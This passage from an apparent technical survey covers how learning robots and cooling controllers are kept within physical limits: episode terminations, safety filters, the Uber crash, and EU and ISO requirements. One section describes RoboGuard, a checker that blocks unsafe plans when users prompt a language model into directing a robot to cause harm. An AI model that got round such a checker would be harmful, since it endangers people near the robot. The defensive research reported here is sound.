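A designer also has to decide which violations should end a training episode. In *LoComposition* (2026), a four-legged robot that exceeds 20 newton-metres of torque or a joint speed of 25 radians per second has at most a 25% chance of termination. If it moves a thigh joint past 1.5 radians, that chance can reach 100%. Because torque and speed violations don't always end the episode, the robot can learn from small overloads.

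In *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation*, Kim, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) trained a self-balancing bicycle robot with a heavy moving upper body to do front flips. They used only sudden cut-offs, ending an episode as soon as the robot exceeded a limit on landing speed, motor torque, joint angle, wheel speed or total mechanical power, which stood in for current. If the robot draws too much current, a protective circuit shuts it down, and if it lands too fast, its frame can break. There was no point in teaching it to recover, because it cannot recover from either failure.

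When Chane-Sane and colleagues made every limit a complete cut-off, their robot learned nothing. The bicycle team avoided this by starting with loose limits and tightening them as the robot improved. They also used each trained policy to produce a more realistic example for the next one to imitate, which raised the success rate in simulation from 49% to 93%. The policy then performed flips on two real robots, but its reward still included small penalties for jerky commands, hard contact and reaching a joint limit.

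### Penalties and limits on the same humanoid

Comparisons on real hardware are rare. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) compared three policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid. One used penalties for jerky commands, one used Constraints as Terminations, and one used their own method, DeCap. DeCap sets stricter limits for the arms than for the legs, and its termination probability starts to rise when the robot reaches 70% of a limit.

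| Policy | Arm joint acceleration (rad/s²) | Leg joint acceleration (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalties | 3.82 | 11.37 |
| Constraints as Terminations | 3.77 | 11.20 |
| DeCap | 1.75 | 10.72 |

The penalties did about as well as the older termination method. DeCap's advantage in the arms is partly due to its tighter limit. It restricted arm acceleration to 20 radians per second squared, while the older method applied the leg limit of 600 to the whole body. A fair test would have given both methods the same limits.

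DeCap carried an unfamiliar 1.2 kg load over grass, gravel and slopes without help, whereas an operator had to step in to keep a comparison policy stable. The warning zone needed careful tuning, though. When it began at 50% of the limit instead of 70%, training broke down and the robot exceeded its arm acceleration limit 3.5% of the time in simulation, up from 0.1%. DeCap also keeps several negative reward terms, such as a penalty for standing at the wrong height, so it may share the flaw in Constraints as Terminations.

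Stating limits in physical units makes them easier to choose. Panchal and colleagues set their limits by measuring how an existing controller moved. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, earlier trained several kinds of legged robot with constraints and needed to tune only one reward coefficient.

### What sits below the policy

Terminations apply only during training, so a deployed robot depends on its learned behavior and any limits its designers placed below the policy.

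Olsen and Alexis (2026), in *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a layer for Olympus, a jumping robot designed for Mars. Two motors drive each leg's linkage, so a pair of angles can be impossible even if each angle is allowed on its own. A safety filter restricts each target angle and the sum of the pair, both in simulation and on the robot. The simulator also caps torque at 10 newton-metres for walking and 12 for turning in mid-air, but allows full motor torque for jumping. Only the turning policy has run on the real robot, which rotated 90 degrees in 2.6 seconds.

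Limiting the angles a policy can request does not fully limit how far the joint moves. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes a software layer that narrowed the range of a real robot's knees, because the researchers could not modify its built-in controller. The layer stops the policy from requesting an angle outside that range, but a hard push can still move the knee past the limit until the controller pulls it back.

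Other protections deal with failures that no reward covers. In *SLIM* (2025), a four-legged robot with an arm stopped automatically if its computer froze or its network connection dropped. The operators also had a stop button. They enforced the thermal limit themselves, checking the motors' temperature and pausing when necessary, because the robot moved unpredictably when its motors were very hot.

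*Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes an industrial arm that solves a block puzzle. A mask removes illegal moves from the agent's choices, while separate software keeps the joints 5 to 10 degrees from their limits and stops the arm if it meets a force above 5 newtons. The software responds within 100 milliseconds and slows the arm at up to 2 m/s². An arm moving at 0.5 m/s would still travel about 6 centimetres while braking, so the force of a collision can exceed 5 newtons.

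| Machine | Limits in the reward or training rule | Limits outside the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spot | Penalties for torque, joint speed and acceleration | Torque cap in the simulator |
| Badminton robot | Penalties for torque and joint speed, constraint on arm current | Fuse |
| Bicycle robot | Episode ends for excess torque, power, joint angle or landing speed | Protective shutdown for excess current |
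| Lunar robot (simulated) | Terminations for leg torque, leg speed, falls and impacts | Arm limits in the low-level controller |
| Olympus | Rewards for smooth, safe movement | Joint-angle filter, torque caps in simulation |
| Puzzle-solving arm | None of the limits described above | Move mask, joint margins, force stop, emergency stops |

### Cooling buildings and data centres

Cooling plants change slowly, so their controllers have time to consider many possible settings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes Google and DeepMind's tests of one such controller at two commercial sites. The agent chose settings such as the temperature of the chilled water and was rewarded for using less energy, while limits on comfort and equipment stayed outside the reward.

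The program enforced those limits in two ways. For limits on the settings themselves, such as a minimum water temperature, it left forbidden settings out of the list of options. For limits on the result, such as how warm the building would get, a neural network predicted the result of each option, and the program removed any option predicted to break the limit. The agent then chose from the remaining options.

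Suppose the water must leave the plant at 5°C or above, and the building must stay below 24°C. The program never evaluates a water temperature of 4°C. It might evaluate 9°C and reject it because the network predicts that the building will reach 24.5°C. The water limit is a hard limit, but the building limit is only as reliable as the network's prediction. If the network predicts 23.8°C when the building would actually reach 24.5°C, the program allows the setting.

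The agent reduced energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The approach grew out of work in Google's data centres, where DeepMind reported average energy savings of around 30% in 2018. The program there discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against the operators' safety limits. The local control system then checked them again, and operators could take back control at any time.

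Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on past records and ran it in working data centres for 2,000 hours. It cut cooling energy by 14% to 21% without breaking a safety or operating limit. These percentages depend on how efficient each site was before, so they do not show which method is best.

Industrial planning often needs a similar division. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine simulated tasks, including running power stations, blending fuels and scheduling maintenance. In an electricity storage task, the reward covers the cost of fuel, backup power and unmet demand. If the agent asks a battery to charge faster than it can, the simulator lowers the command to the battery's maximum rate and records a separate cost for the excess. This separate cost serves the same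 purpose as an intervention penalty.

### Why Uber switched off a car's emergency brake

An outside limit can protect people only while it is on. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its automated system was driving.

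The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report gives Uber's reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. Volvo had also not designed its brakes to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. The emergency brake had been built for a human driver, and Uber had not adapted it to work with its automated driving system.

Uber's own system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause sudden, unnecessary manoeuvres. The car hit her at about 39 miles per hour, and at that speed it travelled more than 17 metres during the one-second delay.

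Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The safety board named the test driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber moved its radar to a different frequency, left Volvo's braking system on and removed the one-second delay.

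A safety filter on a learning agent can have the same two problems, even though the crash did not involve reinforcement learning. Its interventions may conflict with the new controller, and false alarms may make it a nuisance. To keep the F-16's ground-collision system from becoming a nuisance, its designers measured when pilots would find a recovery intrusive. Uber handled false alarms by delaying its system's response, which also delayed the response to a real emergency.

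### Robots directed by language models

A language model can turn an instruction such as "inspect the loading bay" into a plan for a robot. It usually does this without any reward for the robot's movements, so there is no penalty to adjust for a particular site. Users can also prompt the model into producing a dangerous plan.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a separate checker between the language model and the robot. A second language model, which the user cannot address, turns general safety rules and a description of the surroundings into specific rules in a formal logic, such as "never enter the area where people are working". A conventional program then compares the first model's plan with these rules and changes any part that conflicts with them.

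In tests with prompts designed to make the robot cause harm, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without making the robot worse at carrying out safe plans. The conventional program can check a plan exactly, but only against the rules it receives. If the second language model does not detect that people are working in an area, the program has no rule to enforce there.

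A plan checker whose rules cover places and tasks, but not torques, may approve a plan to carry a box across an empty room even if the box is too heavy for the arm. The robot therefore still needs limits on force, speed and joint angle in its lower-level controllers.

### What the law and the robot standard require

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", including those that learn. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. If software performs a safety function, the machine must also record data on its safety decisions and keep that data for a year.

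The regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The regulation does not prescribe a particular design, but a fixed limit in a separate controller fits these requirements much better than a torque penalty that the agent can outweigh with task reward.

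The regulation is stricter if machine learning performs the safety function itself, because an independent body must then assess the product before it goes on sale. This rule covers a learned network that decides when to stop, but not a learned walking policy with a conventional emergency stop.

The current international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218:2025, requires an emergency stop, a protective stop that other safety equipment can trigger, and safety functions that meet set reliability requirements. When a person guides a robot by hand control at reduced speed, the robot may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. The function that enforces this limit has to keep working when a trained policy makes a mistake, so a manufacturer cannot comply by showing that the policy usually moves more slowly.
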